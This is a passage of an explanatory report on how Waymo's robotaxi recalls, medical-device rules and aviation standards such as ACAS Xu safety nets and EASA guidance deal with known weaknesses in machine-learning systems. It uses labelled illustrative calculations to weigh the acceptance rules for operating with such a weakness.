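| Flooded roads, April 2026 | 3,791 | 5th and 6th generation |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 5th generation, capable of driverless freeway driving |
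| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 5th and 6th generation |

The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report that gave 3,871 vehicles for the November recalls, but that is the June figure. Rivers gives the correct figure, 4,488, for both the closed-lane recall and the one Waymo filed the same day about police officers directing traffic.

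The school-bus query covers 172 fewer vehicles than the school-bus recall. Waymo may have retired some cars in the meantime, but the public documents don't explain the difference. These figures count cars that ran the affected software, whether or not they misbehaved.

### One symptom, several causes

To a bystander, the school-bus incidents all look alike because in each one a car passes a bus it should have waited for. A team that groups incidents by what the car did will put them all in one category and may look for a single cause.

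Suppose a team has 100 recordings of its cars driving past stopped school buses. In 60, the software classified the car as blocking the bus. In 30, it didn't recognise the bus's signals, and in 10, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. A perfect fix for the first cause would leave the other 40 cases unsolved. If the team tests the fix only on recordings of the first kind, the new version will pass every test and the team will expect the problem to disappear.

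The fix can also send more work to another weak part of the system. If the cars now wait for buses and ask for help three times as often, the 10 wrong answers become 30. The fix then removes 60 failures but adds 20, so the total falls by only 40, to 60.

The team can separate these causes with the same kind of replay that the fog team used, but giving the software the correct state of the bus's lights. The team then needs to record each cause as a separate entry with its own closing test.

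#### Safeguards that fail together

Several parts of the June freeway remedy depend on the car recognising a construction zone. When the car detects that it may be in one, it slows down and uses an improved response to emergency vehicles, so neither measure helps if recognition fails. Even with perfect recognition, the improved response might not have applied on Interstate 280, because the police were slowing traffic on a road that, as far as the reports show, was open.

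Suppose cars meet 100 closures and fail to recognise 10. Better priorities and lower speeds can prevent trouble only at the 90 the cars recognise. A map of planned closures can help with some of the other 10 because it doesn't depend on the cameras. If the map lists 80 of the 100 and the cars avoid those, they still have to recognise the remaining 20, and at the same rate they would miss about 2. The map won't help with closures that start early or follow a crash, and those are probably also harder to recognise, so the real number of misses would be higher.

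The entries also came in groups, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 5 November. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, so if one enters a closed lane, the next probably will too. A team should therefore not treat the 13 spring entries, which happened on only three days, as 13 independent tests of the system. Blocking that stretch for the whole fleet after the first entry could prevent repeats, but someone, or some software, has to notice that entry within minutes.

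### How to count regressions

Waymo says the school-bus failure was a regression, meaning that older versions handled the buses correctly and the August release didn't. The freeway recall, however, covers systems dating back to March 2022 and doesn't identify a particular release as the cause, so the weakness may have been there from the start.

Machine learning researchers call a single regression a *negative flip*. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) studied them in image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They defined the negative flip rate as the share of test cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong:

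$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the right answer for case $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. For a driving system, passing a test counts as giving the right answer.

Suppose a company runs an old and a new version through the same 10,000 simulated scenarios:

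| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 9,650 | 50 | 9,700 |
| **Old version fails** | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| **Total** | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The new version lowers the failure rate from 3 to 2 per cent, but it fails 50 scenarios that the old one passed, a negative flip rate of 0.5 per cent. These regressions make up a quarter of its failures. The overall rates show only the net effect of 150 improvements and 50 regressions. A release with 250 improvements and 150 regressions would have produced the same rates, so a team has to compare the versions scenario by scenario to find the regressions.

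The team also has to look at which cases flipped. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 scenarios involve stopped school buses, and the old version passed 19 of them. If 15 of the 50 regressions are in this group, the new version passes only 4. The average barely changes because these scenarios make up 0.2 per cent of the tests. But driving past 15 stopped school buses could easily do more harm than 150 smoother lane changes prevent, so the team should weight each flip by how often the situation occurs on the road and how much harm it could cause.

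Some flips are noise. If a scenario includes random sensor errors or random behaviour by other drivers, the same software may pass it once and fail it the next time. The team can measure this by running the old version twice. If each scenario has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing this way in each run, the second run would show about ten negative flips in 10,000 scenarios.

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new model partly to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples that the old one got right. But a model that stays close to its predecessor may have less room to improve. The method also protects only behaviour that the training examples cover. If they include no stopped school buses, the new model may not wait for them even if the old one did.

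Fixes can cause new failures. Waymo built its priority-vehicle feature because a car that stays stopped can hold up an ambulance. The November update made the car stay stopped for a school bus even if the car seems to be blocking something, so its regression tests should include an emergency vehicle coming up behind while the car waits. The June freeway update gave construction zones priority over other hazards, so its tests should include another hazard beside the cones. Waymo wrote that it validated the November update successfully but didn't say which tests it ran.

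### Failures per encounter

To find out whether a fix worked, one would compare the share of encounters with the situation in which the cars failed, before and after the fix. The public record contains only partial counts of failures and no counts of encounters.

Even a rough estimate of the failure rate around stopped school buses is difficult. Koopman puts the Austin fleet at 200 cars. If each car met one stopped bus per school day, the fleet had about 7,000 encounters in the seven weeks before 5 November, and 14 violations would be a failure rate of 0.2 per cent. If each met only one a week, there were 1,400 encounters and the rate was 1 per cent. How often the cars meet stopped buses matters when judging a fix, because ruling out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure.

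Comparisons with human drivers have the same problem. Koopman divides 24 violations by 200 cars to get 12 per 100 cars, and estimates about 1 per 100 for human drivers in the area. But a taxi on the road all day passes far more school buses than a car that spends most of the day parked. If it passes ten times as many, the two rates per bus encountered are almost the same. Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers isn't backed by a published encounter rate either.

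Koopman's other comparison avoids this difficulty. He quotes an Austin school police official as saying that about 98 per cent of drivers who received a violation in the first semester didn't receive a second, whereas Waymo's fleet received them repeatedly. Unlike a fine for a human driver, a single update can in principle correct every car at once, but only if it addresses the right cause.

The freeway counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how many closures the cars encountered. Waymo reported 13 entries into closed lanes in April and May and 11 from 1 October to 9 November. If its cars met 650 closures in the spring, they entered 2 per cent of them. If they met 5,500 in the autumn, the rate fell to 0.2 per cent and the June update was a large improvement, but if they met 550, the rate stayed the same. The larger fleet Waymo drove in the autumn would tend to meet more closures,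 though the company also claims to have become better at routing cars around planned ones.

Waymo could probably count encounters from its own logs, but a bus that the car never recognised may not be logged as a bus. The school district's cameras don't depend on the car's perception, so comparing the two sources would give a better count of the failures. Suppose the cameras record 20 passes in a term, Waymo's monitoring records 25, and 15 appear in both, making 30 different incidents. Waymo has found 15 of the cameras' 20, or 75 per cent. If it finds the same share of all passes, its 25 imply a total of about 33, so both sources missed roughly three. This method, which biologists use to count animals, assumes that the two sources miss incidents independently. They might both miss a bus hidden behind a lorry, for example, and the true total would then be higher.

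## How do medicine and aviation handle weaknesses they know about?

In the United States, makers of aircraft and most higher-risk medical devices need a regulator's approval before anyone uses the product. They therefore have to tell the regulator about known weaknesses and explain why the product is acceptable despite them. Carmakers instead certify their own vehicles, so Waymo could install its school-bus and freeway updates without a regulator's approval.

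### Defects that ship with a medical device

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, allows manufacturers to release software with known defects, which it calls residual anomalies. Manufacturers must document these defects before release. If a software failure could injure someone, they must also evaluate the defects and make sure that none contributes to an unacceptable risk. After release, they must investigate problem reports, look for trends in them and inform the people affected where appropriate.

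In its 2023 guidance on device software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers for a list of the known defects they are leaving unfixed. For each defect, it asks how they found it, what caused it "where possible", how it affects safety, and why they aren't fixing it. Manufacturers can therefore list a partly understood weakness without knowing its cause.

This duty suits ordinary bugs better than the limits of a learned model. Suppose a program's specification requires it to find 90 per cent of collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It finds 92 per cent overall, but only 80 per cent on images from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. The standard's definition of an anomaly also covers deviations from what people expect from experience, so the manufacturer would have a weak case for not listing this shortfall, even though the program meets its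 specification. Automotive engineers wrote ISO 21448 for weaknesses of this kind.

Users learn about a known weakness mainly from the labelling, which includes the instructions for use. US rules require the labelling of prescription devices to state relevant hazards, contraindications and precautions, so the manufacturer could write that the program is not for portable X-rays. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices published in January 2025, the FDA also asked for known limitations and results by patient group. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) noted that the draft closely ties transparency to unbiased outcomes. AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

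A label restricts use only if people follow it. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 portable X-rays a month, and 50 show a collapsed lung. Without a restriction, the program misses 10 of them. If staff follow the label for 70 per cent of the portable images, the program still processes 300 and misses about 3 collapsed lungs. The manufacturer could instead make the software reject all portable images, but staff would then lose its help with the 40 cases it would have found.

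If the weakness kills or seriously injures someone, the manufacturer generally has 30 days to report the death or injury to the FDA. It has ten working days to report a correction it makes to reduce a risk to health.

### A retinal screening system in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had a known weakness with poor photographs of the retina. Blur or darkness can hide the signs of disease, so Google built the system to reject such photographs. In an earlier test on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, the system found 97 per cent of the cases that needed referral, while human graders found 74 per cent. But the test included only photographs that were good enough to grade.

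Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, studied the system's use in Thailand by observing screenings and interviewing nurses at 11 clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21 per cent. Many clinics had no room they could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dark.

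At first, nurses had to refer every patient with a rejected photograph to a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. If the system rejected photographs of the left and right eye independently, 38 per cent of patients would have at least one rejected. The real share was probably lower, because when the photograph of one eye is too dim, the other often is too.

The researchers changed the procedure without changing the model. Eye specialists began reviewing the rejected photographs with the patient's records to decide whether the patient needed to travel. Like a taxi's remote assistant, this is an interim remedy, but the specialist has more time to answer. The study doesn't measure how many unnecessary journeys the change prevented.

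A later study followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022). The system found 91.4 per cent of the cases that threatened a patient's sight, compared with 84.8 per cent for the retina specialists who checked its work. These figures support using the system, but they can't show how much the new procedure helped.

### Approving the next version in advance

A manufacturer that retrains a model normally needs a new FDA review if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA reviews specified changes before the manufacturer makes them. The plan covers the planned modifications, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations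 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 18 August 2025 to replace a December 2024 version, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

For a retinal system like Google's, an invented plan could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Modification | Retrain on dark photographs, so that the system rejects fewer than 10 per cent of images instead of 21. |
| Method | Test on patients from clinics that supplied no training data. On photographs that the old version rejected, the new one must find at least 85 per cent of disease, with 95 per cent confidence. |
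| Impact | The new version may accept photographs that it can't read. Specialists therefore check a sample of those it newly accepts. |

If the new version detects the disease in 90 per cent of the patients who have it, the manufacturer needs about 100 such patients in the test to rule out a true rate below 85 per cent. If one in 20 patients has the disease, that means testing about 2,000 patients whose photographs the old version would have rejected. Under the plan, the manufacturer can release the new version without another application only if it passes.

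The guidance also covers how each modification affects the rest of the device. Such effects mattered in Waymo's school-bus problem, where a new prediction method combined badly with an older feature. But a written plan would have prevented the failure only if someone had thought to test the combination on stopped school buses. A plan also doesn't cover the repair of a weakness found after the FDA approved the plan, unless the repair fits one of the listed modifications. Plans are most useful to teams that already know what triggers a weakness and are waiting for data.

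Other regulators are adopting predetermined change control plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has issued guidance to harmonise these plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). Devices based on generative AI are harder to fit into such a plan because their possible outputs vary widely. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on how to evaluate these devices before approval and monitor them afterwards.

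### Aviation: keeping the old table where the network fails

Aircraft software can also enter service with known defects. Under DO-178C, the main standard for this software, the manufacturer gives the certification authority a summary of unresolved problem reports and any resulting limits on function. The flight manual lists operating limits for pilots. If a dangerous weakness appears later, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive, which owners must follow.

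For one learned system, researchers have gone further and worked out exactly where a neural network can be trusted. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones, related to the one Lee and colleagues stress-tested. Once a second, it chooses one of five instructions: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It looks up the answer in a table of about 4 gigabytes, but a current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory.

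A neural network can imitate the table in far less space, but it makes mistakes. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) finds that such networks do worst where the aircraft has to turn to avoid a collision. An average over all situations hides this, because at distances above 10,000 feet about 95 per cent of the table's answers are "no turn needed". In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) simulated whole encounters with an early version and found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors and an intruder flying in a straight line.

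Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed a hybrid that uses the network only where they have verified it and keeps the table elsewhere. It works as follows:

1. **Divide the inputs into boxes.** The table lists fixed values for each input, and these values form the edges of the boxes. With five inputs there would be about 37 billion boxes. The team therefore fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second, and assumed that they had already lost their vertical separation. That left three inputs (the distance to the intruder, its direction and its heading) and 304,000 boxes.
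2. **Look up the permitted answers.** For each box, the team collected the table's instructions at the corners. In 87 per cent of boxes, all the corners agree.
3. **Bound the network's answers.** A program called DeepPoly calculates a range that is certain to contain every output the network can produce in the box. The box passes if every instruction the network could give is among the permitted ones, or $N(b) \subseteq T(b)$, where $N(b)$ is the set of the network's possible instructions in box $b$ and $T(b)$ is the set from the table.
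4. **Check the undecided boxes.** DeepPoly's range can be too wide, so a box that it can't prove may still be safe. Two slower and more exact programs, Reluplex and Planet, examine these boxes.
5. **Store the failures.** The team keeps the table's entries for every box that it couldn't verify. This stored part is the *safety net*.
6. **Choose during flight.** A check module finds the current box. If it is in the safety net, the aircraft uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network.

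For example, if the instruction at every corner of a box is a strong left turn and the network might give a weak left turn somewhere inside, the box fails. If the instruction is a strong left turn at some corners and a weak left turn at others, the network is allowed to give either.

DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each network, and the slower programs took two to three days. Damour and colleagues report that the safety net, which stores the failed boxes, takes up about 4 kilobytes for each of the two networks they selected. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 170 boxes out of 304,000. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, give 162 and 39 kilobytes for the same study, possibly because they count the stored data differently. By either count, the safety net's size is negligible beside that of the networks, which take up 122 to 218 megabytes.

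The guarantee covers only one pair of speeds, which the team considers usually but not always the worst case. It also shows only that the hybrid agrees with the table, so the hybrid would share any flaws in the table. Lee and colleagues found near collisions when they simulated a prototype of ACAS X itself.

#### Checking every point

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. Instead of proving something about whole boxes, they ran the networks on every combination of inputs in the tables and stored each wrong answer:

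| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

In the second system, the 2.2 per cent of cases that the networks get wrong take up 99 per cent of the memory. Both systems would still fit on a current flight computer, and a more compact file format could shrink the larger one to about 20 MiB. A full-scale ACAS Xu would need much more memory, because each of its parts would have about 1.2 billion combinations instead of 54,000.

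This check is complete only for the listed combinations. In flight, the system rounds the actual situation to the nearest listed combination. The turning system lists directions 9 degrees apart, so an intruder can be more than 4 degrees from the direction the system uses to choose its instruction. Damour and colleagues' boxes cover the space between the listed combinations, which is an advantage of the older method.

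### Why this doesn't work for camera images

Dividing three inputs into roughly 67 intervals each produces about 300,000 boxes. An image of 100 pixels, each either light or dark, has $2^{100}$ possible versions, about $10^{30}$. The fog team's camera has millions of pixels with many levels of brightness, so the team can't check or store every case.

The fog team's other problem is that it has no table to compare its network with, and a bigger computer wouldn't solve that. ACAS Xu's table gives the correct instruction for each listed situation, but no such table exists for "there is a person in this image". The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report on engineering with learned components, points out that nobody knows how to write down such a property precisely. Researchers can prove that small changes to the pixels won't alter some networks'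 answers, but their methods don't scale to large networks. They also cover few of the changes that matter on a road, since fog alters nearly every pixel.

The hybrid also has to identify which box its inputs fall in. ACAS Xu gets its inputs as numbers from other equipment, so the check module only has to compare them with the edges of the boxes. If the equipment reports the wrong position, the module may select the wrong box, and the proof doesn't cover that error. A car would have to detect thick fog from its own images, and the component that does this can be wrong too.

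The fog team could still use the method for a small part of the taxi. If a network chose the braking force from the car's speed, the distance to an obstacle and the grip of the road, engineers could check it box by box against a conventional formula. That would guarantee the right braking force only when the detector has found the pedestrian, so it would not have helped the man the detector missed.

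### European rules for learned systems in aircraft

Europe's detailed rules for machine learning in aviation are still proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the first set on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Another proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual parts of aviation.

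EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how much they leave to people. Level 0 systems only process information, level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention. EASA's first proposal covers systems that assist or work with people. In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance that also explores level 3 and reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August.

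EASA's approach makes known limits part of the application for approval. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer has to define an operational design domain for the learned component itself, which also guides which data the developer collects. EASA suggests that authorities ask what the system should not be used for, whether the tests cover edge cases, and how the operator will notice if performance declines. It also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", which applies to Waymo's remote assistant too.

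In its guidance, EASA also asks for a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. For large networks, the limits from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful. A safety net avoids the problem because the developer has already checked every listed input. Christensen and colleagues report that conventional methods have worked for some learned systems whose failure would have moderate consequences, but that the most critical systems need new methods.

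### The three sectors side by side

The rules differ most in what happens before a changed model goes into use:

| | Road vehicles (US) | Medical devices (US) | Aircraft (Europe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Record of a known weakness** | The company's own safety analysis; a recall report if it is a safety defect | List of residual anomalies and an assessment of their risk | Unresolved problem reports and the limits that follow from them |
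| **Who is told** | NHTSA, owners and the public, once there is a recall | The FDA on application; users through labelling | The authority on application; pilots through the flight manual |
| **Limits in the meantime** | Restricted operating conditions, runtime monitors | Labelling, or software that rejects unsuitable images | Operating limits; in research, a return to the old table |
| **Approval of a changed model** | None in advance; NHTSA can investigate a remedy afterwards | A new review for significant changes, unless an approved plan covers them | The authority approves major changes; rules specific to machine learning are pending |

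Prior approval forces a developer to write down its tests before seeing the results, but it also slows urgent repairs. Waymo's flood restrictions reached every car within four days, and few people would want a company to wait months for permission to make its cars more cautious. The case for prior approval is stronger for lasting fixes, such as the November school-bus update, because a wrong fix can stay in use for months.

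All three sectors depend on data that may not match the conditions where the system is used. The National Academies give the example of an imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed at one that treats mainly veterans or rural patients. Cases that were rare in the training data may be common there, which raises the error rate. A fleet that moves to a foggier city has the same problem.

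Medicine and aviation also can't rely on a system to detect inputs it can't handle. According to the report, a network learns only the features it needs for its task, so it may fail to detect a new kind of object that differs from familiar ones in other features. A retinal system can reject a dark photograph because someone identified darkness as a problem, but it may still give a confident answer about a disease that was absent from its training data.

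For systems that work with images, verification therefore still depends on testing. The National Academies want developers to keep repeating the data cycle after release. A change control plan gives developers a legal way to do part of that cycle, but the corresponding rules in European aviation are unfinished. There is little evidence that any of these arrangements reduces harm. The Thai field study had no comparison group, the aviation guarantees come from simplified research systems, and nobody appears to have compared the three sectors on how often known weaknesses recur after a fix.

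## When is it acceptable to keep operating with a known weakness?

A company that knows of a weakness has to decide whether its cars can stay on the road until the repair is ready. Waymo wrote in *Safe to deploy* (2025) that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready for deployment. Competing acceptance rules can lead to different decisions about the same car.

### Four acceptance rules

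- **No unreasonable risk.** ISO 26262 calls a risk unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in its context. The rule contains no number, so developers have to turn it into criteria of their own. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 both use this rule, with human driving as the baseline.
- **As low as reasonably practicable.** Under this rule from British safety law, an operator must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth.
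- **Better than human drivers on average.** Engineers call this a *positive risk balance*. Werling and colleagues require $k_s \cdot \lambda_{x,\text{system}} < \lambda_{x,\text{human}}$, where $\lambda_x$ is the rate of injuries at severity level $x$ and $k_s$ is a safety factor. The system has to pass at every level.
- **At least as safe as a careful human in each situation.** Koopman wants a robotaxi to behave, in any specific situation, at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver would.

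*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes another rule, GAMAB (from its French initials), which compares a new system with existing or previous ones. If the rule were applied to software releases, a version that is safer than human drivers but less safe than its predecessor would fail.

To see where the four main rules disagree, suppose the fog team's taxis drive 50 million miles, 1 per cent of them in fog. The table compares them with average human drivers and with careful ones over the same trips. All the numbers are invented:

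| People injured | Average drivers | Careful drivers | Taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in fog | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Others in fog | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Anyone in clear weather | 96 | 58 | 43 |
| **Total** | **100** | **60** | **50** |

The taxis halve the total but triple the number of pedestrians injured in fog.

With 50 injuries to the human drivers' 100, the taxis pass the "better on average" test on total injuries if the safety factor is 1, and just fail if it is 2. They could also fail on severity. If three of their injuries are deaths and only two of the human drivers' are, the taxis don't have a positive risk balance at the highest severity level.

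If the taxis must do at least as well as a careful human driver in every situation, they fail, because they injure six pedestrians in fog and careful drivers would injure one. Their better record in clear weather doesn't make up for this.

Under the "as low as reasonably practicable" test, the answer depends on what else the company could do. If it stopped the taxis in fog and average drivers made those trips, four people would be injured in fog instead of seven. The company would struggle to argue that preventing three injuries doesn't justify giving up 1 per cent of its miles, so it probably fails the test. It might pass if the only available measure were to close the whole service.

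Under the standard of **no unreasonable risk**, the taxis pass if the company's criterion is total injuries, and fail if it has set a separate limit for pedestrians in fog. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* notes that it is still unclear how the two regulations would handle concerns beyond net accident statistics.

If the company stops the taxis in fog, the remaining service can pass all four rules, and total injuries fall from 50 to 47. The conflict is harder to resolve when a restriction raises the total. Suppose the taxis injured three pedestrians in fog and nobody else. Giving those trips to average drivers would raise the number of people injured from three to four. Koopman's rule would still require the restriction, because careful drivers would injure only one pedestrian.

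### The argument for keeping the service running

When an Austin television station asked Waymo about its cars passing stopped school buses, the company answered that they had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers, according to Koopman. Spelled out, the argument for continuing needs five premises:

1. Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do.
2. That record applies to the current software and to the situation in dispute.
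3. If the service stopped, enough of its riders would travel in human-driven cars.
4. No narrower restriction would remove the danger and keep most of the benefit.
5. It is fair to expose the people affected by the weakness to the remaining risk.

#### How good is the overall record?

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or 82 per cent fewer. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

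The figure for human drivers comes from police records, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises this figure to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, independently reached a similar result. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. For all police-reportable crashes, the reduction was 68 per cent. It ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the sample was small and the crash rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers.

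The first premise is therefore well supported for city streets. But the comparison group is all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so the record doesn't show that Waymo's cars match a careful driver. Waymo uses a stricter benchmark in its collision-avoidance tests, a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger.

#### Does the average cover the current software?

Waymo pools crashes from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few in each group for a reliable comparison. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw definitive conclusions from miles driven earlier (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

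Pooling crash data across software releases can hide a large change in one release, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the latest release drove the last 10 million miles and had injury crashes at twice the previous rate. The pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.69 per million miles, and the reduction relative to human drivers would still round to 82 per cent. The doubled rate, 1.34, would also be far below the human rate. Software changes therefore do little to weaken the claim that the cars are safer on average. They matter much more for a single situation, because one release can make the cars perform badly where they previously did well.

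The crash record also leaves out some of the situations in dispute. It covers only surface streets, so it can't show that freeway driving is safe. In November 2026, California's DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", while the company's city-street service continued, providing more than half a million rides a week. The record includes streets with school buses, but it counts only crashes, so the cars' passing of stopped buses would affect the average only after someone got hurt.

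#### Would riders end up in riskier cars?

Without Waymo, some riders would travel in a human-driven car, while others would take a bus, walk or stay at home. Taxis also drive empty miles that no private car would need. At Waymo's published rates, the service still prevents injury crashes on balance if more than about 18 per cent of its miles replace human driving (its injury-crash rate of 0.67 divided by the human rate of 3.77). This assumes that the people who would otherwise drive are as safe as the average driver. Professional drivers may be safer, but Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with human taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

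#### Is a narrower restriction available?

Koopman argues that Waymo should have moved stopped school buses outside its operational design domain (ODD) early in the series of incidents, because its cars were handling them wrongly, and kept them outside until it had validated a fix. In the meantime, its cars would have avoided places where buses were loading whenever possible, and shut down safely if they met one anyway.

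The Austin school district wanted Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours, but that would have increased the risk of injury crashes if human drivers had covered the same miles. Suppose Waymo had driven a million fewer miles over one term (60 miles a day for each of 200 cars on about 85 school days). At Waymo's published rates for Austin, its cars would have about 0.5 injury crashes over that distance, and human drivers about 3.3. About one in nine of the district's 24 recorded violations would have to injure someone to do as much harm as the extra crashes.

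The case for continuing to operate is weaker if we count only crashes that cause serious injury or death. Waymo's cars have had none in Austin, while human drivers have 0.17 per million miles. By that measure, the suspension would be worthwhile if more than about one violation in 140 seriously injured or killed a child. Nobody has published an estimate of that probability.

Koopman also suggests measures that would restrict Waymo's driving much less. Waymo could avoid scheduled school bus stops when buses are due, or treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off. The district has reportedly had a bus-tracking app since 2016. If such measures removed 2 per cent of the million miles, handing those trips to human drivers would add only about 0.05 injury crashes. Of the two measures, only avoiding the stops would help when a car fails to recognise a bus.

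This makes the fourth premise the weakest. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo restricted only part of its service during the June freeway recall, keeping its cars off highways until they had new software. After the November ban, Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so a restriction needn't stop a company from gathering evidence for a fix.

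Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation model in which deploying cars early, when they were slightly safer than human drivers, prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. The model is a good argument against withdrawing the whole fleet, but keeping cars away from bus stops wouldn't delay the rest of the service.

#### Who bears the risk?

A child crossing in front of a school bus hasn't chosen to take any risk, unlike a robotaxi passenger, who chooses to ride and gets a trip in return. Koopman therefore objects that Waymo has no right to gamble with the child's safety, even if the odds are good. He adds that a human driver couldn't contest a ticket for passing a school bus by pointing to an otherwise excellent driving record.

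Waymo's best answer is that the same children cross other streets, where its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. A child could be safer overall despite the added danger at the bus stop. This answer works only when everyone in the affected group also benefits. It would not justify using a detector that regularly misses people in wheelchairs, for example, because they would face the higher risk on every street.

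Koopman's rule depends on how finely one divides situations. If "driving in the city" is one situation, the rule comes close to judging average performance, but if "a man in a dark coat at dawn beside a red lorry" is another, nobody will have enough data to test it. If a good car were tested in 1,000 situations, and each test had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing it, it would fail about 50 by chance. Koopman says he isn't demanding perfection everywhere, and concentrates on clear-cut situations that a reasonable human driver would have well under control. A bus with flashing lights qualifies, but a pedestrian in thick fog is a harder case, because a careful driver may not see him either.

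### How a company decides on a release

Waymo has published an outline of how it decides whether to approve a release. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) list twelve criteria and say there is no need to choose between assessing average outcomes and assessing behaviour in single situations. One criterion compares predicted collision rates with those of human drivers, and another covers traffic rules and can use success rates per encounter. Others cover cybersecurity, cars that block traffic, and monitoring after release.

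At Waymo, three groups take part in the decision. The owner of each testing method proposes targets and reports how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves the targets and the release. Waymo sets or reconfirms targets before each evaluation so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

At Waymo, a known weakness doesn't automatically block a release. If a risk is still above "very low" after the company has tried to reduce it, it becomes an "escalated issue", which needs approval and a deadline for a fix. Waymo grades its collision-avoidance tests by groups of scenarios, and good results can offset bad ones within a group. A failure at a foggy crossing might therefore hold up a release if fog had its own group, but be offset by better results in a broader one.

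The Safety Board also decides how to deploy the release. It can leave denser fog out of the ODD, introduce the software gradually, limit the fleet's total mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city with more difficult weather. Limiting mileage reduces exposure while the company is still uncertain about the failure rate. The fog team's 299 clean tests supported an upper bound of one hazardous event per 50,000 hours. If 20 cars drive ten hours a day for the first 30 days, the expected number of events is at most 0.12, compared with 1.2 for all 200 cars.

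The final step is a judgement. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine all the risks of such a complex system into one number, and no criterion formally outranks the others. They also leave out Waymo's numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell whether the school-bus behaviour met them, or whether the board knew that it didn't and accepted the risk. Separate staff examine the process, but they also work for Waymo.

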